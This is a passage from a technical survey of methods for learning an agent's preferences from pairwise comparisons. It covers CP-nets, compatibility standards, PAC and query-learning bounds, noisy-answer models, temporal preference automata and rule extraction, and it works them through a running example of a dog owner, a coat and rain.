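| KLM, night, Heathrow | Aeroflot, day, Gatwick | She prefers KLM, night flights or Heathrow |
| Aeroflot, night, Heathrow | KLM, day, Heathrow | She prefers Aeroflot or night flights |
| KLM, day, Heathrow | KLM, night, Heathrow | She prefers day flights |

The last column follows because she would have chosen the other flight if she preferred its value on every feature where the two differ. The third choice shows that she prefers day flights. The second then shows that she prefers Aeroflot, and the first that she prefers Heathrow. No other separable net fits these choices. If she later prefers an Aeroflot night flight to Gatwick over an Aeroflot day flight to Gatwick, no separable net fits all her choices. Her preference between day and night flights might then depend on the airline.

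Lang and Mengin distinguish three standards for how well a net fits a set of comparisons:

- The net entails every comparison.
- The net is strongly compatible with the comparisons if a single preference order satisfies the net and agrees with all of them.
- The net is weakly compatible if, for each comparison, some order that satisfies the net agrees with it. Different comparisons may need different orders.

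A learner can check in polynomial time whether some separable net entails the data. Deciding whether a separable net is strongly or weakly compatible with the data is NP-complete, even though reasoning with a separable net takes only linear time.

Lang and Mengin argue that the easiest standard to check, which requires a CP-net to entail every preference, is too strict. They describe someone who wants both to get rich and to have beautiful weather tomorrow, but would rather get rich. No CP-net entails all of her preferences, because CP-nets leave such trade-offs open. Likewise, a learner that required entailment would have to reject every net as soon as our agent chose between D and F, including the net that correctly describes the agent's swaps.

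Weak compatibility is useful for groups. For example, everyone in a group may want both a fine dinner and a $50 award, but some would give up the dinner and others the money. Their choices contradict each other, yet each choice is weakly compatible with a net that makes both features goals. Strong compatibility suits a single agent better because it requires all the answers to fit one order.

Compatibility with an agent's comparisons can be weak evidence that a net is correct. A swap, which compares two states that differ in one feature, rules out half of all separable nets. If the states differ in ten features, the comparison rules out only the nets in which the other state is better on all ten, which is one in 1,024. A net can therefore fit many such comparisons and still be wrong about several of the agent's goals.

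### Learning from random examples

Leslie Valiant published the standard theory of learning from random examples in 1984. In this theory, a learner is probably approximately correct (PAC) if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its rules misjudge at most a fraction ε of new examples from the same distribution it learned from. The learner must also work in polynomial time.

For a learner whose rules always fit the data it has seen, the theory gives a simple bound. Suppose there are |*H*| possible sets of rules. A set that is wrong about more than a fraction ε of examples fits *m* random ones with probability less than e^(−ε*m*). The probability that any of the bad sets fits them all is therefore at most |*H*|e^(−ε*m*). To make this no greater than δ, it is enough to have

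*m* ≥ (1/ε)(ln |*H*| + ln(1/δ)).

Sachdev applies the bound to agents whose preferences follow a single rule that compares two lists of features. Each list can require a feature to be present, require it to be absent, or not mention it, so there are 9^*N* possible rules for *N* features. With ten features, 250 comparisons are enough for the learned rule to be at least 90% accurate with 95% probability. The algorithm is fast. It starts with two lists that each require every feature to be both present and absent, then deletes the requirements that conflict with each new comparison.

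Without further assumptions, the bound gives no useful guarantee if the agent can have any number of rules. With ten features there are about 3.5 billion possible rules, and the agent could have any subset of them. The formula then gives a bound of 24 billion comparisons, although there are only 523,776 pairs of states. The learner may need far fewer comparisons than the bound.

CP-nets are a much smaller class. In a 2016 tutorial, Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi count 488 possible nets for three binary features and about 4 × 10²¹ for six. The bound depends on the logarithm of the number of possible nets, so 528 random comparisons are enough for six features at the same accuracy and confidence.

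The learner still has to find a net that fits the data. *Ceteris Paribus Preference Elicitation with Predictive Guarantees* (Dimopoulos, Michael and Athienitou, 2009) proves that this is intractable even under several simplifying assumptions. *The Complexity of Learning of Acyclic Conditional Preference Networks* (Alanazi, Mouhoub and Zilles, 2018) explains that this result makes fitting an acyclic net to comparisons NP-hard even if the number of parents per feature has a fixed limit, which can be as low as two, and the two states in each comparison differ in at most two features.

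Dimopoulos and colleagues avoid the problem by restricting the data to comparisons they call transparent, a class that includes all swaps. On such data, their algorithm is a PAC learner and finds a net that entails every comparison.

A PAC guarantee applies only to comparisons from the distribution that produced the data. If D and F again always vary together, a learner that attributes every preference to D will predict new comparisons of this kind perfectly and satisfy the PAC definition, but it may be completely wrong about fleas. The guarantee covers only predictions, so identifying goals also requires comparisons in which the features vary separately.

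### Learning by asking

A learner that chooses its questions can vary one feature at a time. Learning theorists distinguish two kinds of question. In a membership query, the learner presents two states and asks whether the agent prefers the first to the second. In an equivalence query, the learner presents a complete net, and the agent either confirms that the net is correct or gives a comparison that the net gets wrong.

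*Learning Conditional Preference Networks with Queries* (Koriche and Zanuttini, 2009) shows that a learner cannot learn acyclic nets efficiently from equivalence queries alone. Their later article, *Learning Conditional Preference Networks* (2010), proves this even when every counterexample is a swap. An agent can keep giving counterexamples that reveal very little. If the learner can also ask membership queries about swaps, it can identify the net exactly. The number of queries depends on the size of the rules but grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

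The logarithm comes from binary search. Suppose there are 1,000 features, and the learner has found one context where the agent wants a coat and another where it does not. The contexts may differ in hundreds of features. Starting from the first context, the learner changes half of these features to their values in the second and asks about the coat again. If the answer changes, a feature in that half is responsible. If not, changing the other half as well must reverse the answer, so the learner searches there. The learner keeps halving the set this way and, after about ten questions, finds a single feature that reverses the answer.

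This search needs two contexts with different answers, which can be hard to find. If the agent wants a coat only under a rare combination of conditions, a learner that tests random swaps may never come across that combination. An equivalence query solves this problem by requiring the agent to supply the exception, but few people could inspect a large net and point out a mistake. In practice, a learner can use its current net until the agent makes a choice that contradicts it, though the absence of contradictions doesn't show that learning is finished.

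Alanazi and colleagues use only membership queries because they consider them easier to use with real people. Their algorithms identify nets exactly, using a number of queries that the researchers prove is close to the minimum. They also argue that no algorithm that uses only membership queries can match the logarithmic growth that Koriche and Zanuttini achieve with both kinds of query. Under certain assumptions, their algorithm for nets with at most one parent per feature also works when some answers are missing or wrong.

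Alanazi and colleagues use two measures of how difficult a class of nets is to learn to judge how close an algorithm is to the minimum. One is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which here is the largest number of swaps for which the nets in the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. With only the features D and C, there are four swaps, two of each feature. The VC dimension is 3, because the nets can produce every pattern of answers for the two swaps of C and one swap of D. If the answers for C differ, then C depends on D, and the one answer for D fills in D's table. The nets can't produce every pattern for all four swaps, because some patterns would require C and D to depend on each other, which would form a cycle.

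With *n* features, we can put them in order and let each depend on all the earlier ones. Their tables have 1, 2, 4, … and 2^(*n*−1) rows, and we can fill in every row freely. The total is 2^*n* − 1, and Alanazi and colleagues prove that this is exactly the VC dimension of acyclic nets with binary features. If no feature has more than *k* parents, the same construction gives at least

2^*k* − 1 + (*n* − *k*)2^*k*.

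This corrects an earlier bound by Koriche and Zanuttini, which fails for large *k*. For twenty features with at most two parents each, the formula gives a VC dimension of 75. By a classical result, the number of queries a learner needs is at least log₂(4/3), or about 0.415, times the VC dimension, even if it can use both kinds of query, so here it needs at least 32.

The other measure, the teaching dimension, is the number of examples that a teacher who knows the net would need, in the hardest case, to rule out every other net in the class. It is a lower bound on the number of membership queries, because a learner must also collect enough examples to rule out every other net.

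For our agent, if each feature can have at most one parent, six swaps are enough to rule out all other acyclic nets:

- Two swaps of C, one in the rain and one out of it, with fleas held fixed, give different answers. They show that D is the parent of C and complete its table.
- Two swaps of D, one with fleas and one without, give the same answer, so D does not depend on F. It can't depend on C either, because that would create a cycle.
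- Two swaps of F, one out of the rain with a coat on and one in the rain without a coat, give the same answer. If D or C were the parent of F, the answers would differ.

If features could have more parents, the teacher would need ten of the 12 swaps. Most of the reduction in swaps therefore comes from an assumption about the agent that the six answers do not test.

Sachdev learns both conditional desirability statements and trade-off statements by asking questions. The algorithm starts with every such rule with at most *k* conditions. For each pair of opposite rules, it asks about a context where all the other features are absent, then about contexts where a few are present, and finally about one where all are present. Each answer eliminates the rules that contradict it. For a fixed *k*, the number of questions is polynomial in the number of features.

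Sachdev claims that this method is completely accurate if no rule in the agent's preferences has more than *k* conditions. But it can leave false rules in place. Suppose we add a fourth feature, S, for clean shoes, and allow up to two conditions. To learn about the coat, the algorithm queries the agent's preference in contexts where none, exactly one, or all three of D, F and S hold. Only the last context has both F and S, and there the agent is out of the rain and prefers no coat. So the algorithm keeps the rule that no coat is desirable when the dog is flea-free and the shoes are clean. This rule is false in the rain, but the algorithm never queries a rainy context with both of those features.

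A learner that limits the number of conditions also misses longer rules. Each extra condition halves the number of comparisons that a rule covers, so Sachdev expects the loss to be small. If the agent has equally many rules of every length and the learner stops at three conditions, it misses about one eighth of the comparisons. Sachdev gives the same estimate for agents with more long rules than short ones, but the thesis's formulas give about five sixteenths if the number of rules of each length is proportional to that length, and nine sixteenths if it is proportional to the length squared. The limit is therefore safe only for agents with few exceptions to their general rules.

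### Tests with simulated users

*Learning CP-net Preferences Online from User Queries* (Guerin, Allen and Goldsmith, 2013) tests a learner that works much like the one we ran by hand. It first asks which value of each feature the user usually prefers, such as gold or red for a guitar's color. It then asks about random pairs of complete outcomes, which can differ in several features. For each feature, it looks for a table without parents that fits the answers. If there is none, it tries one parent, then two, and so on. In the paper's example, a customer usually prefers gold, but prefers red if the guitar is a light Fender. No table with one parent fits her answers, so the learner tries two.

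The learner fills in each table using a method from Dimopoulos and colleagues that turns the problem into 2-SAT, which computers can solve in linear time. Each row of the table is a yes-or-no choice, and each constraint links at most two choices. The learner accepts a set of parents once it has a certain number of relevant comparisons and the table fits them all.

The users were randomly generated CP-nets with up to five parents per feature. Guerin and colleagues measured how often the learned net gave the same answer as the original, counting only the pairs that the original could rank with a quick check. For nets with as many arrows as features, they report these averages:

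| Features | Best number of comparisons per feature | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | 97% |
| 7 | 14 | 89% |
| 8 | 11 | 85% |
| 9 | 10 | 81% |
| 10 | 9 | 72% |

Most of the remaining cases were pairs that the learned net could not rank. With ten features and ten comparisons per feature, the nets agreed on 65% of pairs and disagreed on 2%, and the learned net could not rank the other 33%. With twenty features, the nets agreed on between 50% and 60% of pairs and disagreed on less than 1%.

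Requiring more evidence sometimes made the results worse. With twelve features, agreement fell from 65% to 42% when Guerin and colleagues raised the requirement from ten comparisons per feature to twenty. They suspect overfitting, in which a model follows its data so closely that it predicts new cases badly. But disagreement also fell, from 2% to 1%, so the learned nets were leaving more comparisons undecided, not getting more of them wrong.

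The limit on parents mattered more. For dense nets with seven features and up to five parents each, agreement was 90% when the learner's limit was also five, 70% when it was four and 25% when it was one.

These results show that the learner can recover a CP-net from a user who has one, but not that people's preferences have this form, a question Guerin and colleagues were studying separately. Little data was available to test this; Allen, Goldsmith and Rossi noted in 2016 that there were no databases of CP-nets and few datasets of preferences over outcomes with several features.

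Michael and Papageorgiou (2013) describe their paper, *An Empirical Investigation of Ceteris Paribus Learnability*, as the first empirical study of an algorithm that learns CP-nets reliably and efficiently. *Query-based learning of acyclic conditional preference networks from contradictory preferences* presents a learner that tolerates inconsistent answers and reports tests of it on synthetic and real data.

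### Learning trade-offs

The simplest model of trade-offs is a strict priority, or lexicographic, order. To find one, the learner looks for a feature where the agent always prefers the state with one particular value whenever two states differ in that feature. The learner puts this feature first, discards every comparison in which it differs, and repeats the search on the remaining comparisons.

Suppose the learner has all 28 comparisons from ranking 1 and uses the features D, F and "the coat is right". In 16 comparisons, the states differ in D, and the agent always chooses the state with D. In eight of the remaining 12, the states differ in F, and the agent always chooses the state with F. In the last four, the states differ only in the coat. With ranking 3, the search fails at the first step because, for every feature, the agent chooses the state without it over a state with it at least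 once.

If the data are incomplete, several features may pass at the same step, and the learner then can't tell which has priority. Lang and Mengin also consider lexicographic orders a very restrictive model that doesn't often match people's preferences in practice.

With additive weights, several small goals can together outweigh a large one. Each comparison gives a linear inequality in the weights, so a learner can find weights that fit by linear programming, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity subject to linear inequalities. Many sets of weights usually fit. One way to choose among them is to make the weights add up to 1 and satisfy every inequality by the largest possible margin. For ranking 1, this gives 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7 for D, F and the right coat, and for ranking 3 it gives 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9. These are the weights we used to construct the two rankings, rescaled to add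 up to 1.

The match comes from how we chose the weights. We used small whole numbers that leave a gap of at least 1 between different states, and maximising the margin favours weights like these. An agent with weights of 1,000, 2 and 1 also has ranking 1, so linear programming would still give 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If no weights satisfy all the inequalities, the learner can allow some violations and minimise their total size.

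In answer set programming, a logic program describes the possible solutions to a problem. Weak constraints in the program can combine strict priorities, weights and conditions. Each weak constraint penalizes solutions that meet some condition, and has a priority level. The program compares two solutions by their total penalties at the highest level, and uses the next level only to break a tie.

Four weak constraints produce ranking 1. The higher level has a penalty of 1 for being in the rain. The lower level has penalties of 2 for fleas, 1 for wearing a coat while out of the rain and 1 for not wearing one in the rain. For ranking 3, we put all four constraints at the same level, with penalties of 4, 3, 2 and 2.

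Mark Law, Alessandra Russo and Krysia Broda developed a method for learning such constraints from examples of which solution is better. It searches for the shortest set of constraints that orders the examples correctly. The learner does not need to know in advance that "the coat is right" is a useful feature, because it can find the two conditions about coats itself. But when several sets of constraints fit, choosing the shortest relies on an assumption about the agent. If D and F always vary together, one constraint about rain is shorter than two about rain and fleas, so the method will leave out fleas even if the agent cares about them.

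### Noisy answers

People do not always answer the same question in the same way. The Bradley–Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who described it in 1952, treats each answer as partly random. The probability that the agent chooses state *x* over state *y* is

*P*(*x* over *y*) = exp(*U*(*x*)) / (exp(*U*(*x*)) + exp(*U*(*y*))).

The probability of choosing *x* over *y* depends only on the difference in their utilities. If the utilities are equal, the agent chooses each state half the time. If the utility of *x* is higher by 1, the agent chooses *x* 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 4, the agent does so 98% of the time. The difference in utility equals the natural logarithm of the odds of choosing *x*, so if an agent chooses *x* three times as often as *y*, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.10.

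Suppose utility is the sum of the weights *d*, *f* and *m* for D, F and the right coat, and the learner asks three questions 20 times each:

| Question | Answers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The right coat alone, or none of the three | 16 to 4 | *m* = ln 4 = 1.39 |
| F alone, or the right coat alone | 12 to 8 | *f* − *m* = ln 1.5 = 0.41 |
| D alone, or F alone | 15 to 5 | *d* − *f* = ln 3 = 1.10 |

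The estimated weights are 2.89 for D, 1.79 for F and 1.39 for the right coat. The learner can use these weights to predict a trade-off that is not in its data. F and the right coat together have a utility of 3.18, compared with 2.89 for D alone, so the agent should choose D alone about 43% of the time.

This prediction is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 14% to 77%, because the learner has only 20 answers to each question. The learner can't tell whether the agent's preferences are closer to ranking 1, in which D outweighs the other two goals together, or ranking 3, in which it does not. It would do better to ask about this trade-off directly.

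Real data usually include comparisons between many different pairs of states. The learner then chooses the weights that make the observed answers most probable, a method called logistic regression. Features that vary together are still a problem. If D and F always change at the same time, the data determine only the sum of their weights.

Noisy answers also give the learner information that perfect answers do not. In the Bradley–Terry model, the frequency of each answer shows how far apart the two states are in utility. This assumes that the agent makes more mistakes when the states are closer in utility, at exactly the rate the formula gives. If the agent never makes a mistake, there is no best estimate, because larger weights always fit slightly better. The model also assumes that answers are independent, so if an agent remembers its first answer and repeats it 19 times, the learner will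 count 20 pieces of evidence when it has only one.

### Goals that depend on the order of events

All of these methods compare states described by which features hold, but some goals also depend on the order of events. An agent that puts on its coat before going out in the rain stays dry, while one that puts it on outside gets wet. Both end up in the rain with a coat on, so a learner that records only those two features would treat the outcomes as the same.

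*Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rahmani and Fu, 2025) proposes a method for learning such preferences. Each comparison is between two finite sequences of events. A goal is a set of sequences, such as all those in which the agent puts on its coat before going out. The learner must find both the goals and the agent's preferences among them.

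They represent the result as a preference automaton. A finite automaton reads a sequence one event at a time and moves between a fixed number of internal states according to what it reads. A preference automaton also ranks the ways in which a sequence can end. For our agent, three internal states are enough:

- Dry without a coat, which is where it starts.
- Dry with a coat, which it reaches if the agent puts on its coat first. Going out in the rain then changes nothing.
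- Wet, which it reaches if the agent goes out without a coat. Putting on the coat afterwards changes nothing.

If the agent cares only about staying dry, the automaton ranks the two dry endings equally and both above the wet one. It therefore ranks "coat, then rain" above "rain, then coat".

Rahmani and Fu prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether any automaton below a given size fits a set of comparisons. Their algorithm always finds the smallest automaton equivalent to the true one if it is given what they call a characteristic sample, a set of comparisons with enough information to identify the agent's preferences. They demonstrate the method on a robot motion-planning problem.

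The guarantee holds only if the sample contains the right comparisons. If an agent always puts on its coat before going out, the data contain no sequences with the opposite order, and the learner can't determine whether the order matters. It would need the agent to compare "coat, then rain" with "rain, then coat", just as it needs a swap to separate D from F.

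## How much of the preference order a set of rules preserves

When a learner replaces an agent's ranking with a short list of rules, it may lose part of the ranking. There are three ways to judge what survives:

- Truth: every rule holds in the agent's preference order.
- Completeness: the rules entail every comparison between two states.
- Accuracy: the learner's predictions from the rules match the agent's answers in most comparisons.

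A list of rules that is both true and complete preserves the order exactly. Truth alone is a weak standard, since an empty list contains no false rules. *More-or-Less CP-Networks* (2012) notes that a CP-net can also be true of many different rankings.

### What goals alone entail

Doyle and colleagues prove that goals rank one state above another only if making some of the first state's achieved goals fail produces the second. Wellman and Doyle prove the same for any exact framing.

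In the running example, D and F are the goals and the coat is the remaining feature, so the goals determine preferences only between states in which the coat is the same. Four states have the coat on, and the goals order five of the six pairs among them. The exception is the pair of being dry with a flea-ridden dog and being wet with a flea-free one. The four states without the coat also give five ordered pairs, so the goals entail ten of the 28 comparisons.

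The proportion of pairs that the goals put in order falls quickly as the number of goals grows. If all *n* features are goals, they order 3^*n* − 2^*n* pairs of states. That is 19 of 28 pairs with three goals, 11% of the pairs with ten, and 0.6% with twenty. Wellman and Doyle call this incompleteness extreme.

### From 22 comparisons to 28

With the two rules about the coat as well, the learner we ran by hand had 22 comparisons settled and 14 rankings left. A grid of the eight states shows where these numbers come from:

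| | Dog free of fleas | Dog has fleas |
|---|---|---|
| Out of the rain, no coat | A1 | B1 |
| Out of the rain, coat on | A2 | B2 |
| In the rain, coat on | A3 | B3 |
| In the rain, no coat | A4 | B4 |

Each step down a column makes the agent worse off. It first puts on a coat it does not need, then goes out into the rain, then takes off the coat. Each step from left to right gives the dog fleas, which is also worse. By transitivity, a state is better than any other state that is neither in a higher row nor in a column further left.

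Each column therefore contains six settled pairs. Between the columns, A1 beats all four B states, A2 beats three, A3 beats two and A4 beats one, which adds ten settled pairs for a total of 22. In the six open pairs, the A state is lower in the grid than the B state.

To count the rankings that fit, we merge the two columns into one list without changing the order within either. There are 70 ways to do this, and in 14 of them every A state comes before the B state in its row.

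The rule that D outweighs F when the coat stays the same puts both B1 and B2 above both A3 and A4, which settles four of the six open pairs. The other two are A2 against B1 and A4 against B3. The order of one pair doesn't affect the order of the other, so four rankings remain.

In both of these pairs, the agent chooses between a flea-free dog and the right coat. The rule that F outweighs having the right coat puts A2 above B1 and A4 above B3, which completes ranking 1. We have to hold D fixed in this rule. Under Doyle and colleagues' definition of relative desire, everything that "the coat is right" depends on can vary, including the rain. The rule would then also put A4 above B1, which contradicts ranking 1.

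| Rules | Comparisons settled | Strict rankings that fit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40,320 |
| D and F are goals | 10 | 280 |
| Also the two rules about the coat | 22 | 14 |
| Also "D outweighs F" | 26 | 4 |
| Also "F outweighs having the right coat" | 28 | 1 |

(The counts treat every rule as a strict preference in every context where it applies.)

For an agent with ranking 2, one extra rule is enough. If F outweighs D, then A4 is above B1, so the whole of the first column is above the whole of the second. For an agent with ranking 3, "D outweighs F" is false, because this agent prefers A3 to B2. Its ranking takes three extra rules:

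1. D outweighs F if the coat is right in both states or wrong in both. This puts B1 above A3 and B2 above A4.
2. F outweighs D if the coat is on in both states. This puts A3 above B2.
3. F outweighs having the right coat if D stays fixed.

The number of rules needed depends on the neighbours in a ranking, which are pairs of states with no other state ranked between them. Some rule must compare each pair of neighbours directly, because a chain of comparisons would have to pass through a state between them. If the rules cover every pair of neighbours, the rest of the ranking follows by transitivity. Ranking 1 has seven pairs of neighbours. Four are swaps of the coat, "D outweighs F" covers one, and "F outweighs having the right coat" covers two.

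Fargier and Mengin give a larger example, adapted from earlier work, in which someone plans a holiday. She can leave now or next month, go to one of three cities, and fly or drive, which makes 12 holidays and 66 pairs. She makes five statements:

- She would rather leave now, whatever the city and means of travel.
- All else equal, she prefers city 3 to city 1, and city 1 to city 2.
- If she leaves now, she prefers to fly, all else equal.
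- If she leaves now, she would rather fly to city 1 than drive to city 3.
- If she leaves later, she prefers to drive, whatever the city.

These rules determine her preference in 64 of the 66 pairs. The other two pairs compare flying to city 2 with driving to city 1 and with driving to city 3, when she leaves now.

### Accurate but false

A false rule can improve a learner's predictions. Suppose a learner describes an agent with ranking 3 using the complete set of rules for ranking 1. The two rankings differ only in how they order A3 and B2, so the learner predicts 27 of the 28 comparisons correctly. The CP-net alone contains no false rules, but it predicts only 22. The learner therefore predicts the agent's choices better with the false rule, but is wrong about what the agent would give up when its two goals conflict and the coat is on.

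Accuracy also depends on how the learner handles pairs that its rules leave open. One method is to count the rankings that fit the rules and predict whatever most of them agree on. Of the 14 rankings that fit the net, the numbers with each answer are:

| Open pair | Rankings with the A state higher | Rankings with the B state higher |
|---|---|---|
| A2 and B1 | 9 | 5 |
| A3 and B1 | 4 | 10 |
| A3 and B2 | 10 | 4 |
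| A4 and B1 | 1 | 13 |
| A4 and B2 | 4 | 10 |
| A4 and B3 | 9 | 5 |

The majority answers together give ranking 3. But this method treats all 14 rankings as equally likely, and nothing the agent has said supports that. The method gets one comparison wrong if the agent has ranking 1 and three wrong if it has ranking 2.

Like a PAC guarantee, an accuracy score depends on which comparisons it covers. A learner that misjudges only the pair A3 and B2 scores 96% over all 28 pairs, but 0% for an agent that only chooses between those two states.

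### Reading every rule off a table

We found the rules above by inspecting rankings we already understood. Obiedkov's *From Preferences over Objects to Preferences over Concepts* gives a systematic way to find every true rule of a certain form. It uses formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics that studies which objects share which attributes. The basic regularity in formal concept analysis is an implication, which holds in a table if every row with certain attributes also has certain others.

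Under Obiedkov's rules, a state with the features in list *B* is at least as good as a state with the features in list *A* if the two states agree on the features in list *C*. To test such rules, we make a table with one row for each ordered pair of states. Each row records which features the first state has, which the second has, and which they agree on because both have them or neither does. A final column records whether the second state is at least as good as the first. He proves that a rule is true of the comparisons exactly when the corresponding implication holds in the table, meaning that the final column contains "yes" in every row where the first state has *A*, the second has *B*, and the two agree on *C*.

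Suppose an agent with ranking 1 has compared three states, all with its coat on. One has both D and F, one has only D, and one has only F, and the agent prefers them in that order. The table has six rows, if we leave out those that compare a state with itself:

| Row | First state has | Second state has | They agree on | Second at least as good? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | D, F | D | D | no |
| 2 | D, F | F | F | no |
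| 3 | D | F | neither | no |
| 4 | D | D, F | D | yes |
| 5 | F | D, F | F | yes |
| 6 | F | D | neither | yes |

A true rule must not apply to any row with "no", so its conditions must include something that each of those rows lacks. Row 1 lacks "the second state has F" and "they agree on F". Row 2 lacks "the second state has D" and "they agree on D". If we take one condition from each row, we get four combinations, and all of them also exclude row 3. The shortest true rules are therefore:

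- A state with F is at least as good as any state that agrees with it on D.
- A state with D is at least as good as any state that agrees with it on F.
- A state with both D and F is at least as good as any other.
- Two states that agree on both features are equally good.

Every other true rule of this form adds conditions to one of these four. Obiedkov's *Parameterized ceteris paribus preferences over atomic conjunctions under conservative semantics* (2017) describes the general search as finding minimal transversals, the smallest sets that contain at least one item from each of several given sets. He proves that the shortest true rules that hold nothing fixed form a minimal basis, the smallest set from which all the others follow, and that the shortest true rules with features held fixed are enough to derive the rest of that kind.

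The four rules are true but incomplete, because they do not entail that the state with only D is better than the state with only F. We cannot add the rule that a state with D is at least as good as a state with F, because it is false in row 1, where the first state has both. The language cannot require that a feature be absent. Obiedkov solves this by adding a negated copy of each feature. We can then write that a state with D and no F is at least as good as a state with F and no D, which is true and settles the missing comparison.

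Checking whether one rule follows from others can also be slow. Obiedkov's algorithm splits each feature the rule does not mention into three cases: only the worse state has it, only the better state has it, or the two states agree on it. If existing rules cover every combination of cases, the new rule follows. Ten unmentioned features give 59,049 combinations. Obiedkov's *Modeling ceteris paribus preferences in formal concept analysis* (2013) proves that the problem is coNP-complete, so a fast method for all cases is unlikely to exist. Because of this splitting, one rule that holds only a few features fixed can also stand for exponentially many rules that hold all else equal.

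### Predicting comparisons with new states

The rules from the table also cover the state with neither D nor F, which the agent has not compared with any other state. They predict that each of the other three states is at least as good as this one, and no rule supports the reverse. Under ranking 1, all three predictions are correct.

The list of shortest rules can grow exponentially with the number of features. Obiedkov's *Ceteris Paribus Preferences* (2013) shows how to make the same predictions without writing out the list. It adapts a method for abduction, which is reasoning from a conclusion back to facts that would explain it. Here, the conclusion is that the second state in a new pair is at least as good as the first. An explanation is a set of facts about the pair that occur together in some row with "yes" and in no row with "no".

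Suppose the first state has neither feature and the second has only D. In this pair, as in row 5, the second state has D and the two states agree on F. None of the "no" rows contains both facts, so the learner predicts that the second state is at least as good. In a simple version of this search, the learner takes each "yes" row, keeps the facts it shares with the new pair, and looks for a "no" row that contains all of them. The work grows with the number of "yes" rows times the number of "no" rows, not with the number of possible rules.

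These predictions assume that the combinations in the data are typical. Obiedkov shows how this assumption can fail, using five lunches from a restaurant menu. The diner prefers every lunch with vegetables to every lunch with pork, so "vegetables over pork" is true of the data. But every lunch with pork also comes with chocolate mousse, and she may dislike only the combination. Obiedkov suggests stating the preference more cautiously as "vegetables over pork with mousse" and recording separately that pork always comes with mousse. The learner can still derive the stronger rule for this menu, but it will not apply that rule to a restaurant that serves pork with ice cream.

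A single careless answer can also make a good rule false. Obiedkov suggests replacing implications with association rules, which are judged by their accuracy and so can have exceptions, but need support from a sufficiently large amount of data.

### Orders that rules cannot shorten

Some orders have no complete CP-net. One example is the order of a person who most wants both shoes on, then neither, then only the left, then only the right. Her preferences between states that differ by one shoe show that she prefers both matching states to both states with one shoe on. But they don't show whether she prefers two shoes to none, or only the left to only the right, because each of those comparisons changes two features. Four rankings fit, so even a CP-net with a cycle can be true of her preferences without being complete.

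Each rule in a CP-net compares states that differ in one feature, so a net can settle a whole strict ranking if and only if every pair of neighbours in the ranking differs in one feature. An agent's ranking of a door meets this condition if it runs, from best to worst, sanded and lacquered, sanded and bare, unsanded and bare, and unsanded and lacquered. None of our three rankings of the dog owner's states meets it.

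Fargier and Mengin point out that a more general language, whose statements can change any number of features at once, can express any preference order. We can write the order "in extension", comparing whole states with whole states, but the resulting complete set of rules is just a copy of the ranking.

Short rules are possible when one rule covers many neighbours. McGeachie and Doyle (2002), in *Utility Functions for Ceteris Paribus Preferences*, give four rules that order all 16 states with four binary features in the same way as binary numbers from 0 to 15. In their notation, 1 means that a feature is present, 0 means that it is absent, and an asterisk means that it has the same value in both states:

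| Rule | Pairs of neighbours it covers |
|---|---|
| \*\*\*1 over \*\*\*0 | 8 |
| \*\*10 over \*\*01 | 4 |
| \*100 over \*011 | 2 |
| 1000 over 0111 | 1 |

Together the rules cover all 15 pairs of neighbours. With twenty features, twenty such rules would order more than a million states.

A rough count shows that most orders have no such pattern. Ten binary features give 1,024 states and about 2^8,769 strict rankings. Suppose a rule can treat each feature in one of six ways: both states have it, neither has it, only the better state has it, only the worse state has it, the two agree on it, or it doesn't matter. There are about 60 million such rules, and fewer than 2^7,500 sets of up to 400 of them. Each set can be complete for at most one strict ranking, so almost every ranking needs more than 400 rules. Each rule may also mention as many features as a state's description does, so the exact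 rules are not much shorter than the ranking.

A few rules may cover most of an agent's preferences, but a learner cannot assume that a short, exact description of them exists.

### Building a utility function from rules

Many programs need a number for each state so that they can compare any two states quickly. McGeachie and Doyle construct these numbers from rules alone. They draw a graph with an arrow from one state to another whenever a rule prefers the first. If the rules are consistent, the graph has no cycles, and a state's utility can be computed from its position in several ways. One function uses the length of the longest path that starts at the state. Another counts the states that can be reached from it. A third uses the longest path that ends at the state, and assigns lower utility when that path is longer. A fourth numbers all the states in an order that fits the arrows.

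All four agree with every comparison that the rules entail. They differ on the pairs that the rules leave open. For our agent's CP-net, the first two functions give:

| State | Longest path down | Number of states below |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 4 | 7 |
| A2 | 3 | 5 |
| B1 | 3 | 3 |
| B2 | 2 | 2 |
| A3 | 2 | 3 |
| A4 | 1 | 1 |
| B3 | 1 | 1 |
| B4 | 0 | 0 |

If we use the longest path, the agent appears indifferent between A3 and B2, the two states in which it wears its coat and has exactly one of its goals. If we count the states below, it appears to prefer the flea-free dog. The two functions also disagree about how B1 compares with A2 and A3. Neither function matches ranking 1, 2 or 3, although all three satisfy the net. The third function gives the same numbers as the first here, and the fourth can give any of the 14 rankings.

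The differences can be larger when the rules don't mention a state. In one of McGeachie and Doyle's examples, such a state has the lowest utility under the first function and ties for the highest under the third.

McGeachie and Doyle allow states that the rules leave unrelated to be put in any convenient order. This does little harm when choosing an action, because the rules never entail that the available state with the highest utility is worse than another available state. But the utility function also ranks pairs on which the agent has expressed no preference, so a careful learner would keep the rules alongside the function.

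Calculating the utilities can take time exponential in the number of features, because the graph can have exponentially long paths. McGeachie's master's thesis (2002), which has the same title as the paper, reduces the work by dividing the features into groups that don't affect one another, building a function for each group and then choosing weights that keep the original rules true. *Reasoning about soft constraints and conditional preferences* (2009) describes numerical approximations of acyclic CP-nets that preserve the net's information and compare two states in time proportional to the number of features. Using these approximations is faster than testing what the net entails, but they also return a result for pairs of states that the net doesn't compare.

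### Armstrong's partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, faced the same problem when trying to combine a person's many separate preferences into one utility function. He started from partial preferences, which exist within a person's mental model of a situation. *Simple and composite partial preferences* (2019) gives examples such as "this painting is better than that one" and "I don't like getting punched". A partial preference does not cover most of the world.

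His first definition, which follows on from *Partial preferences and models*, closely resembles a preference with all else equal. It divides the variables into a foreground and a background and picks two values of the foreground. A world with one value is better than the same world with the other, whatever the background. This works for "I would rather have a chocolate ice cream than a kick in the groin", but not for "the more people smile, the better", because a comparison of only two values can't express that three smiles are better than two and two are better than one.

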